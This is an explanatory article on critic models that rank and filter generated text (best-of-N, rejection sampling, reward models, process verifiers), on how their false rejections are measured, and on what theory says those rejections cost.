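# Critic models that rank and filter generated text, and the good outputs they reject

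## How critic models choose among outputs, and how their mistakes are counted

A critic model is a machine-learning model that scores text from another model, called the generator. The generator is usually a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the critic separately on examples of better and worse output, then use its scores to choose the best of several drafts or discard weak ones. They do this with chatbot answers, solutions to maths problems, and text generated to train other models.

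Critic models make two kinds of mistakes. A false acceptance is an unacceptable output that the critic passes or ranks first. A false rejection is an acceptable output that the critic discards or ranks below an unacceptable one. Readers can notice a false acceptance, but they never see discarded text, so they can't report that it was acceptable.

### From five drafts to one note

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a note to a neighbour whose dog barks at night. The generator chooses its words partly at random, so one request can produce many different drafts. The five drafts below and their scores are invented.

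| Draft | What it does | Fit to send? | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Politely names the hours and offers a chat | Yes | 0.91 |
| B | Opens by threatening a complaint to the council | No | 0.74 |
| C | Opens with a joke about the dog | Yes | 0.62 |
| D | Makes the request in two blunt, civil sentences | Yes | 0.38 |
| E | Complains about parking | No | 0.12 |

The critic scores each draft separately, taking as input the request and the draft but not the "fit to send" column. A selection rule then turns the scores into a decision, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect.

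Best-of-N samples N drafts and returns the highest-scoring one, here A. Reranking is the general name for ordering candidates by score and keeping the top one. Filtering discards every draft below a threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps A, B and C. Rejection sampling draws drafts one at a time and stops at the first that passes. If the threshold is 0.7 and the drafts arrive in the order E, D, B, the system sends B, the threat, and never generates A.

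Working systems use critics to choose among larger sets of outputs. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school problem, scored them with a critic called a verifier, and returned the top one. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had a web-browsing model write up to 64 answers per question. People preferred the answer selected from 64 to a single unselected answer 68% of the time. In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) ranked generated actions with a classifier that separates moral from immoral ones.

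Filtering suits people who are building a collection. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) generated about 6.5 million short statements of everyday cause and effect and discarded those that scored below a cutoff. But a critic used as a filter can reject every candidate for some inputs, so they left the pairing of generator and critic out of one comparison.

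The term "rejection sampling" is used inconsistently. Nakano and colleagues use it for best-of-N, and *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on web-browsing agents, uses it for keeping the top-scoring outputs as training data. Drawing until one passes, as in the dog example, is closer to the statistical meaning.

### Training a critic

The simpler kind of critic learns from verdicts on single outputs. West and colleagues collected human judgments, correct or incorrect, on 10,000 of their statements. They trained on 8,000 and kept 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. The critic itself was RoBERTa-Large, a language model that people use mostly for classifying text, with a small extra network on top that outputs a probability $p$. Training such a classifier means lowering the binary cross-entropy loss:

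$$L = -\big[\,a\log p + (1-a)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the annotator accepted the output and 0 if they rejected it, so only one of the two terms applies to each example. Confident mistakes increase the loss much more than hesitant ones. For an output the annotator accepted, the loss is about 0.11 if the critic gave $p = 0.9$ and about 2.30 if it gave $p = 0.1$.

The score $p$ is thus an estimate of how likely an annotator is to accept the output, given annotators and outputs like those in the training data. For West and colleagues' critic that meant one annotator per statement. In mathematics the labels can come from an answer key. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers, describes the usual recipe: sample several solutions to each problem, mark each as correct or incorrect, and train on the results. (Cobbe and colleagues in fact used squared error, and found that switching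 to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.)

A reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and choose one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, and the training loss follows from it:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

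$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen output is $y_c$, the rejected output is $y_r$, and the critic's score is $r$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the loss by maximum likelihood, so minimising it makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring output should be chosen about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%.

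The loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of them does not change it. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not show that a draft is acceptable. Training prepared the critic to compare drafts of the dog note with one another. Applying one cutoff to both dog notes and tax advice is riskier, because nothing in the loss puts their scores on the same scale.

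A second problem is that comparing outputs in pairs normally labels one of them "rejected", even when both are good. If an annotator chooses between drafts A and C, both fit to send, the training loss then pushes their scores apart. Nakano and colleagues reduced this effect by letting annotators call a tie and training on it as a 50% preference for each output.

A process critic, also known as a process reward model, scores each step of a solution as the generator writes it. It is typically trained with the same cross-entropy loss, applied to each step. Developers can use these scores to cut off a weak line of reasoning early, but a wrong verdict on one step can end a solution before the generator has finished it.

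### Things that resemble critics

A rule-based checker compares an answer with a stored one using fixed code, without any training, and it also produces false rejections. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which a rule may fail to match even though they mean the same thing. A programmer can fix this by finding the rule and adding a unit conversion, but a trained critic has no equivalent line of code to edit.

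A generator can also grade its own drafts, which the survey lists as self-verification. Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier as separate networks so that they could limit the generator's training and prevent it from overfitting, though they saw no obstacle in principle to merging the two. But they started the verifier from a copy of the generator, because that worked slightly better than starting from the original language model. Their experiments were not designed to test whether such a critic inherits the generator's blind spots. Developers may also give a general-purpose language model written instructions for scoring outputs, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". This model has no specialised training as a critic unless someone fine-tunes it for the purpose.

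The word "critic" has a different meaning in actor-critic reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a model by reward. There, the critic is a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from the current point in the text. Its predictions serve as baselines for the training updates, and its targets shift as the generator changes. It does not choose which output to deliver. The two meanings can overlap, since Cobbe and colleagues' verifier makes a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), and they describe this as a kind of value function.

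### Counting the mistakes

Once a critic has a threshold, each output falls into one of four cells.

| | Acceptable in truth | Unacceptable in truth |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | Correct acceptance (CA) | False acceptance (FA) |
| Critic rejects | False rejection (FR) | Correct rejection (CR) |

Four rates follow from the counts in those cells:

- Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are acceptable: CA / (CA + FA)
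- Recall, the share of acceptable outputs that the critic accepts: CA / (CA + FR)
- False rejection rate: FR / (CA + FR), which equals 1 − recall
- False acceptance rate: FA / (FA + CR)

For example, a critic might screen 1,000 dog notes, 600 of them fit to send. If it accepts 500 notes, of which 450 are fit, its precision is 90% and its recall is 75%, so it rejects a quarter of the fit notes. It also accepts 50 of the 400 unfit notes, a false acceptance rate of 12.5%. If a higher threshold cuts the accepted notes to 250, of which 240 are fit, precision rises to 96%. But recall falls to 40%, and 360 of the 750 rejected notes are fit to send.

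The false rejection rate, the share of good outputs that the critic rejects, is easy to confuse with the share of rejected outputs that are good. In the first case, the false rejection rate is 25%, while 30% of the rejected outputs are good (150 of 500). The two figures can differ widely because they have different denominators.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" swap meanings between fields. People who work on verifiers count "correct" as the positive verdict, so they call a good solution marked wrong a false negative. People who work on safety filters count "harmful" as the positive verdict, so they call a harmless message that the filter blocks a false positive. In both cases, a good output is rejected. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" avoid this confusion.

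These rates can be no more accurate than the labels in the "truth" column. Cobbe and colleagues showed two solutions with correct final answers that their verifier had scored as wrong. The first solution was sound, and they suspected that the phrases "4 times" and "4 potatoes" in the problem had caused the low score. The second reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so they judged its low score to be deserved. Both count as false rejections if only the final answer is checked, but only the first does if the reasoning must also be sound. Labels are harder to settle for the dog notes than for arithmetic, because two sensible people could disagree about whether draft D is too curt.

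### Two ways to lose a good output

With the threshold at 0.5, the critic wrongly rejects draft D. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 keeps D and still excludes E. No threshold can keep draft C while rejecting B, the threat, because C scores lower than B.

The ROC curve plots a critic's recall against its false acceptance rate as the threshold changes, which helps separate a badly set threshold from poor ranking. Changing the threshold only moves the critic to another point on the same curve, because the curve's shape depends on how the critic ranks acceptable outputs relative to unacceptable ones. The five drafts make six pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable output, and the critic ranks four of these pairs correctly. It misranks C against B and D against B.

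Under best-of-five, ranking C and D below a threat doesn't change the result, because draft A still wins and the neighbour gets a polite note. Without A, the threat, B, would win over two decent notes. When one output is enough, a false rejection does harm only if no other good candidate ranks first. Drawing more samples usually produces one that does, unless the critic marks down everything of the same kind.

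That last case is a systematic error, meaning one that depends on some property of the text, such as dialect, format or topic, and so recurs however many samples are taken. Systematic errors do the most harm when the goal is a varied collection. Someone assembling 500 example notes, or a set of examples to train another model on, needs the joking and blunt ones too. If the critic scores bluntness low every time, the collection will show only one way to write to a neighbour. West and colleagues worried that their critic might keep only similar, "safe" statements. They measured how much the surviving statements overlapped in wording and were surprised to find them proportionally more varied than before filtering. This result is reassuring about wording, but it doesn't show whether some kind of content had disappeared.

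### Rescoring in translation and storytelling

Reranking generated text is older than large language models. In the early 2000s, machine translation researchers had their systems list many candidate translations of a sentence, then rescored the list using extra information. In *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, Och, Gildea and colleagues reranked the top 1,000 English candidates for each Chinese sentence. Their best combination of features raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.6 to 32.9. Oracle selection, which always picks the best candidate in the list, scored about 45. Most of the gap arose because the team used the same human translations to choose and grade the candidates. When they chose candidates using one human translation and graded them against the other three, the oracle scored 31.7, compared with 28.3 for the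 system's first choices. Reranking did pass over better candidates, but far fewer than the original gap suggests.

Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, trained their reranker on pairs of candidate translations. They found it hard to say which candidate was better when each was close to a different human translation, and this difficulty remains.

In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018) used four small critics to guide a generator that continued passages from novels and hotel reviews. The critics judged repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice. Three of them were trained with a ranking loss of the same form as Bradley–Terry, which needed no human ratings because the real continuation served as the good example and the bad one came from the generator or from elsewhere in the corpus.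 Rescoring a list of finished candidates did not work well because they were too alike, so the team scored unfinished drafts at every step. In both genres, people judged the result better than the plain generator's text 47% of the time and worse about a third of the time. The paper also shows an early concern about false rejection. Earlier systems had banned any repeated three-word sequence, which also blocked deliberate repetition, so the team trained its repetition critic to tolerate a natural amount.

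### The missing half of the results

Papers on critics tend to report how good the selected text is, because that text is the product and rating the rest costs money without improving it. Nakano and colleagues' evaluators preferred the winner of 64 answers 68% of the time, which showed that the selection helped but not how many of the 63 rejected answers people would have liked just as well. Where an answer key exists, labelling the rejected answers costs almost nothing, which is one reason false rejections are easier to study in mathematics than in moral advice.

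Researchers sometimes have the data to measure how many of a critic's rejected outputs were good but don't report the result. West and colleagues had people rate 3,000 statements from the unfiltered collection, enough to leave at least 1,000 after the strictest cutoff, so the ratings included statements that the critic discarded. The main results give the acceptance rate for statements that survived each cutoff but not for those discarded, although an appendix plots the critic's precision against its recall on held-out labels.

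A reader can often recover the missing figure:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{share kept}}{\text{share acceptable before filtering}}$$

For the first critic of dog notes this gives 0.90 × 0.50 / 0.60, or 75%, as before. The formula works only if people have rated a random sample of the unfiltered text by the same standard as the filtered text, as West and colleagues did. If a paper reports only the precision of its final collection, readers can't tell how many good outputs the critic rejected.

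## What theory says a wrongly rejected output costs

When a critic rejects a good output, the developer can usually generate another one. Some theorists therefore conclude that false rejections do little harm beyond the lost time, while false acceptances do lasting damage. A short algebraic derivation shows that this conclusion largely depends on the critic making only one kind of mistake.

### One prompt and a pass-or-fail critic

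Take one prompt, for which a share $p$ of the generator's candidates is good. The critic passes or fails each candidate. It passes a share $\alpha$ of the bad ones (its false acceptance rate) and fails a share $\beta$ of the good ones (its false rejection rate). A candidate can pass by being good and escaping a false rejection, or by being bad and getting a false acceptance, so the probability of a pass is

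$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

If the draws are independent, all $N$ candidates fail with probability $(1-q)^N$, and at least one passes with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. A candidate that has passed is good with probability $p(1-\beta)/q$, which is the critic's precision. Suppose the system picks at random among the passing candidates and sends nothing if there are none. It then sends a good output with probability

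$$S_N = \big[1-(1-q)^N\big]\cdot\frac{p(1-\beta)}{q}$$

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that this formula is exact for any $N$. Only the first factor contains $N$, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Precision is therefore an upper limit, however many samples are drawn. The table gives the results for $p = 0.3$.

| α | β | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
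| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.997 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue for training process critics to make fewer false acceptances. They support this with a theorem about best-of-N, which they prove using the same algebra. If $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha > 0$, accuracy tends to $p/(p+(1-p)\alpha)$ as $N$ grows, a limit that is below 1 and falls as $\alpha$ rises. If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta < 1$, accuracy tends to 1. They conclude that false rejections only delay convergence and that developers should reduce $\alpha$ first.

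The delay can be long, though the system still reaches 95%. With $p = 0.3$ and no false acceptances, this takes 9 candidates if the critic never rejects a good output, 16 if it rejects 40% of them, and 99 if it rejects 90%.

### Both mistakes at once

The theorem is correct, but each half of it assumes that one of the two error rates is zero, which is true of few real critics. In the last two rows of the table, $\alpha$ stays at 0.1 while $\beta$ rises from 0 to 0.4, and the ceiling drops from 0.81 to 0.72. False rejections cause this permanent loss because fewer good candidates pass while the same number of bad ones do, so the system picks from a worse pool.

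Rewriting the ceiling as odds (good outputs per bad one among those that pass) makes the role of each rate plain:

$$\text{odds at the ceiling} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

The critic affects the ceiling only through the ratio of its recall to its false acceptance rate, $\alpha$, so halving recall does as much harm as doubling $\alpha$. The two still differ in how much they can be improved, though this asymmetry is narrower than the one the theorem suggests. Because $\alpha$ is often small, a developer may be able to cut it by a factor of ten, whereas a recall of 60% can't even be doubled. Reducing $\alpha$ is therefore often the better way to raise the ceiling. However, raising the threshold to cut $\alpha$ also lowers recall, and the ceiling rises only if $\alpha$ shrinks by the larger factor.

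With few samples, the order of importance can reverse. At $N = 1$ the formula reduces to $p(1-\beta)$, and $\alpha$ drops out. For example, Iyengar found that an AI agent resolved 32.5% of a set of real software issues when it submitted its single attempt at each unfiltered, but only 25.1% when a language-model critic filtered out every patch it scored below 0.5. By the formula, the critic rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's proposed planning method used no critic for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

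Iyengar also proves that, in the cases in between, success differs by at most $N\alpha$ from what it would be if the critic never accepted a bad output. With five samples and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, ignoring false acceptances changes the result by at most 0.05. In that range, nearly all of the critic's harm comes from false rejections.

### Errors that fall on the same prompts

So far the critic's false rejection rate, $\beta$, has been the same on every prompt. Suppose now that only its average is fixed, at 0.5, with $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ as before. If $\beta$ is 0.5 on every prompt, the ceiling is 0.68. If $\beta$ is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, the ceiling is 0.81 on the first half and 0 on the second, which averages to about 0.41. These two critics would look the same in an audit that reported only the overall false rejection rate.

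The gap arises because recall has diminishing returns. Raising recall on a prompt from 0 to 0.5 lifts the ceiling from 0 to 0.68, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.13. High recall on the easy prompts therefore can't make up for zero recall on others.

More sampling is harmful on the prompts where $\beta$ is 1, because only bad candidates ever pass there. A system that draws one candidate sends nothing 93% of the time, but one that draws 50 sends a bad output 97% of the time. With $\alpha = 0$ there are no false acceptances, but the system always sends nothing on these prompts, so average accuracy tends to 0.5 and not to 1. The theorem assumes $\beta < 1$, so it does not cover these prompts.

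In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accept that a checker could reject every correct solution to a task, but they consider it unclear whether this happens in practice. It seems more plausible for a trained critic than for the proof checkers they had in mind, because a critic that marks down a dialect or format will do so on every prompt that calls for it.

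There is better evidence that error rates vary from prompt to prompt. Iyengar examined language-model judges on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and found that their recall and false acceptance rate varied with the difficulty of the question. Because of this variation, a calculation with average rates overestimated the benefit of more judgments. For 64 candidates, it predicted that asking for nine judgments instead of one would add 10.0 percentage points of accuracy, but the real gain was 4.8. A calculation that used each question's own rates predicted 4.6.

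False rejections can also cluster by kind of output within a prompt. If half the good notes to the dog-owning neighbour are jokes, and the critic rejects every joke but no other good notes, then $\beta$ is 0.5 on this prompt and the ceiling is 0.68. Both values would be the same if the critic rejected half the good notes at random, so the formula does not reflect the loss of the jokes.

### Critics that give scores

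*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to critics that produce a score instead of a verdict. It proves that for a given prompt, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on the share $p$ of good candidates and the critic's ROC curve. The curve, written $T(F)$, gives the critic's recall at a false acceptance rate of $F$.

Rejection sampling has a fixed threshold, so it uses a single point on the curve:

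$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p\,T(F)}{p\,T(F) + (1-p)F}, \qquad \text{average number of draws} = \frac{1}{p\,T(F) + (1-p)F}$$

This is the precision formula again, with $T(F)$ in place of $1-\beta$ and $F$ in place of $\alpha$. A higher threshold corresponds to a point further down and to the left on the curve, where each output takes longer to find.

Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, since the winner must beat whatever else happens to be in the batch. It therefore depends on the whole curve:

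$$\text{accuracy} = 1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F))$$

Best-of-N fails when a bad candidate gets the highest score. Each of the $N$ candidates is bad with probability $1-p$. For a bad candidate with a given score, let $F$ be the share of bad outputs that score at least as high. Each other candidate scores lower with probability $\psi(F)$, so all $N-1$ of them do with probability $\psi(F)^{N-1}$. The integral averages this probability over the bad candidate's possible scores, and the result is multiplied by $N$ because any of the candidates could be the bad one that scores highest.

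Now let $N$ grow. A number below 1 raised to a high power is close to 0, so the only part of the integral that survives is where $\psi(F)$ is close to 1, and that means $F$ near 0. This is the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve, where the few highest-scoring outputs sit. Rejection sampling ends up in the same corner as the developer raises the threshold. Both methods have the same limit:

$$\text{limiting accuracy} = \frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + (1-p)}$$

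The slope $T'(0)$ is the ratio of recall to false acceptance rate among the very highest scores, so it plays the same role as $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ for the pass-or-fail critic. If some good outputs score above every bad one, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 1.

To test the formulas, Dorner and colleagues sampled and scored 1,000 responses to each of a small set of questions from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' dataset of grade-school math problems. They estimated each critic's ROC curve and used it to predict accuracy, and the predictions were close throughout. Because they used the same responses to estimate the curves and to simulate selection, the test confirms the mathematics more than it shows that the formulas can predict accuracy on a new question.

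### How a critic can reject most good outputs and still choose well

Two invented critics make the role of the corner concrete. Both judge candidates of which 30% are good.

The strict critic scores 60% of the good outputs above every bad one but doesn't separate the rest from the bad outputs. Its natural threshold is just below the scores of that 60%, where it accepts no bad outputs but wrongly rejects 40% of the good ones.

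The lenient critic recognises 60% of the bad outputs and ranks them at the bottom, but it can't tell the other 40% from good outputs. With its threshold just above the bottom group, it never rejects a good output, though it accepts that 40% of the bad ones.

| Best-of-N accuracy | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict critic | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Lenient critic | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

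Best-of-N stops improving as N grows when it uses the critic with no false rejections at its natural threshold. Best-of-N needs only one good output at the top of the list, so the strict critic could be far stricter. If only 10% of the good outputs scored above the bad ones, best-of-100 would still select a good output about 97% of the time.

Published error rates show the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect checkers, cites a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. It also cites a language-model judge that rejected only 16.2% of correct answers but accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If 30% of candidates are correct, the accuracy ceiling is 0.93 with the reward model and 0.52 with the judge. The comparison is rough because the two sets of rates come from different test sets, and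 the wrong answers given to the reward model were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot.

Summarising a critic in one number can obscure this. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the shortfall of rejection sampling partly through Youden's index, which is recall minus the false acceptance rate. A pass-or-fail critic with $\beta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.001$ has an index of about 0.1, barely better than guessing, but its ceiling at $p = 0.3$ is 0.98. A critic with $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ has an index of 0.9 and a ceiling of 0.81 at the same $p$. The index alone would therefore rank the two critics in the wrong order for this purpose. The paper's formula handles both cases correctly because it divides the index by the overall pass rate.

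The pass rate also measures how far selection moves the delivered text from what the generator would have written unaided. Keeping only outputs that pass multiplies each one's probability by $1/q$. That factor is 2.7 for the lenient critic in the last paragraph and about 33 for the picky one. Mukherjee and colleagues study the case where developers limit this shift. They prove that plain rejection sampling exceeds any limit below $1/q$, and they offer a modified version that sometimes accepts an output the critic has failed. So a picky critic may judge the one output it selects very well and still leave most of the generator's range of good outputs unused.

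### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N when both use the same average number of candidates. For example, with the strict critic's threshold just under its top group, 18% of candidates pass, so rejection sampling needs 5.6 draws on average and every output it delivers is good. Best-of-6 uses slightly more draws and is right 74% of the time. It does worse because it always draws six candidates, even if the first is excellent, and must return one even if all six are poor, whereas rejection sampling keeps drawing until a candidate passes.

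Rejection sampling's advantage over best-of-N disappears as the number of samples grows, because both methods approach the same limit. Dorner and colleagues also acknowledge that with rejection sampling, the developer controls the budget only indirectly, through the threshold, and can't easily run the draws in parallel. In their tests on the full GSM8K and MATH500 sets, they capped rejection sampling at 25 draws and counted an empty result as wrong. Rejection sampling still did better at low budgets, and best-of-N caught up at higher ones.

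The proof requires a concave ROC curve, one that gets steadily flatter from left to right. This means a higher score must always be stronger evidence that the output is good. Under this condition, extra samples never reduce the accuracy of best-of-N, but they can if it fails at the top of the score range. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if bad outputs are relatively more common at the extreme top, best-of-N tends to the worst outcome, even when good outputs score higher over most of the range.

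*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports evidence of this problem from an experiment with real reward models, which scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the spread of scores suggested that incorrect ones may dominate among the highest-scoring responses. The gap between best-of-$N$ and oracle selection often widened as $N$ grew, and in some settings accuracy rose and then fell.

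### Why small trials mislead

The strict and lenient critics have identical accuracy at $N = 2$ because both have an area under the ROC curve of 0.8. Best-of-2 accuracy is $p^2 + 2p(1-p)A$, where $A$ is this area, or the probability that a random good output outscores a random bad one. A developer who tested the critics on pairs of candidates would find them equally accurate, although as $N$ grows, one critic's accuracy approaches 1 and the other's approaches 0.52.

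With rejection sampling, performance under small and large sampling budgets depends on opposite corners of the curve. A developer who can draw only a few samples sets a low threshold and relies on the critic to spot the worst candidates. With many draws, the threshold is high, so the critic's top scores need to be trustworthy. A critic may be good at identifying the worst candidates but poor at identifying the best, or the reverse.

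Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at low budgets does not determine accuracy at higher ones. Even if accuracy has been measured perfectly up to some budget and is still rising, it could improve no further or eventually become perfect. If the ROC curve need not be concave, accuracy could even fall to zero. In their experiments, best-of-N accuracy on one GSM8K question was almost the same with different critics up to $N = 3$ and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, critics built on a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model did equally well at low budgets but noticeably differed at higher ones.

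The harm from false rejections therefore depends on how many good outputs remain near the top of the ranking for each bad one. Neither the overall rate of false rejections nor a small trial is enough to determine that harm.

### The ceiling on resampling in code

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for computer programs. Their checker was a set of unit tests (short checks of whether a program gives the expected output) rather than a trained critic, but the algebra is the same. They used two collections of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss many bugs. They accepted a solution if it passed the original tests, and counted it as correct if it passed a much larger set of hidden tests. For each model, they gathered at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

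Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing solutions are, no amount of resampling will make the weak model as accurate as the strong one. This was the case for several of the tested models when compared with GPT-4o.

Iyengar later reported an apparently opposite trend on HumanEval, where the false positive rate rose with model ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The results differ because Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass, which is $\alpha$, while the ceiling of Stroebl and colleagues depends on the share of passing solutions that are wrong. A strong model's wrong solutions are subtler and pass the tests more often, but it produces far fewer of them.

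Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if delivering a wrong program does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct program, deducted a penalty for a wrong one that had passed, and gave 0 if nothing passed, without counting computing time. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, and with a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

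It seems odd that free attempts could do harm. The explanation lies in the mix of tasks, most of which are either easy or hard for a given model. The paper includes a small model of this, with numbers measured for Llama 3.1 8B:

- 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them 87% of the time.
- 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time.
- The tests pass every correct solution and 25% of the wrong ones.

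By the precision formula, a passing solution is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% on a hard one. Solutions to easy tasks usually pass on the first attempt, so a rejection suggests that the task is hard. One rejection raises the probability of a hard task from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt has a negative expected value, so the developer should stop after two.

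*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) extends the point to mathematical problems. It proves that the more attempts it takes to produce an answer the checker accepts, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Experts who rechecked the accepted answers found the same trend.

The tests in this study produced no false rejections, partly because Stroebl and colleagues left out tasks on which some solution failed the original tests but passed the larger set. Including those tasks made no significant difference. Adding false rejections to their small model changes when a developer should give up. If the tests reject 40% of correct solutions, precision on hard tasks falls from 37% to 26%. A single rejection also becomes weaker evidence that a task is hard, raising the probability only to 53%, because attempts at easy tasks are often rejected too. A third attempt therefore becomes worthwhile again.

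### Small errors in step-by-step scoring

A process critic scores an unfinished answer many times, so even a low error rate per step can reject many good answers. If the critic wrongly fails 5% of good steps, each independently of the others, and one failure ends the attempt, only 36% of good 20-step solutions survive.

Using a critic's scores to weight choices, instead of to reject outputs outright, does not remove the problem. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that chooses each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability multiplied by the critic's score. The ideal score for an unfinished answer is its value, the average quality of the finished answers the generator would produce from there. The method works perfectly when the scores equal these values. The paper gives two small examples of what happens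 when the scores are inexact.

In one example, the generator writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is good if it contains no c. The critic is nearly right, but it overrates any unfinished string that ends in a by a small factor, say 10%. As a result, the method chooses a about 52% of the time at each step, when it should choose a and b equally often. The bias is hardly noticeable over a few letters, but it compounds with each step. A 100-letter string of only b's is about 130 times rarer than it should be.

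The method in this example never picks a c, so every string is still good and a check of the outputs would find no mistakes. But some good strings now almost never appear, even though the critic never rejected any of them outright. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the actual and ideal distributions grows at least in proportion to the size of the error times the square root of the length, until the two distributions hardly overlap.

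In the other example, the critic's score for an unfinished answer reflects every step except the newest, so all the options for that step get the same score. One step later, the score shows whether the choice was poor, but a method that only moves forward can't go back and change it.

The remedy is to let the method go back. Rohatgi and colleagues call their algorithm VGB and base it on a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 for problems of approximate counting. It treats all possible answers as a tree, with an empty page at the root, unfinished answers along the branches, and finished answers at the leaves. At each moment it does one of three things:

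- With probability one half it stays where it is, a technical device that makes the walk settle down.
- It may add a step, with a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the critic's score for the lengthened answer.
- It may delete the last step, with a weight equal to the critic's score for the current answer.

With these weights, the walk crosses each link of the tree equally often in both directions in the long run. A finished answer has only one link, and how often the walk crosses it depends on the generator's probability for the answer and the answer's final score. If that final score is exact, the walk visits finished answers in the right proportions no matter how wrong the intermediate scores are, though errors in those scores affect how long the walk takes.

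For answers of $H$ steps and a critic whose scores are within a constant factor of the truth, the walk takes on the order of $H^2$ moves. It may also stop at an unfinished answer and have to restart, which raises the total to about $H^3$. A known refinement would reduce this to about $H^2$. Rejection sampling on whole answers also gets the proportions right and needs no process critic, but it can take exponentially long.

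The experiments are small and mostly favour backtracking. With trained critics on the a-b-c task, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than the forward-only method, and its advantage grew with length. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the ideal spread of lengths better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for the forward-only method. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same (37.4% against 37.0%). The forward-only method did slightly better on the mix of data types, but the difference was within the margin of error.

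The strongest guarantee also requires an exact score for the finished answer, such as whether a program runs or fails. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, even without such a score, VGB avoids the build-up of errors over long answers, but they don't guarantee that it reaches the right distribution.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

Most of the algebra assumes that draws are independent. Separate draws for one prompt may well be, but the formulas fail when applied to averages over many prompts. Iyengar gives an example from a set of 128 competition problems, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

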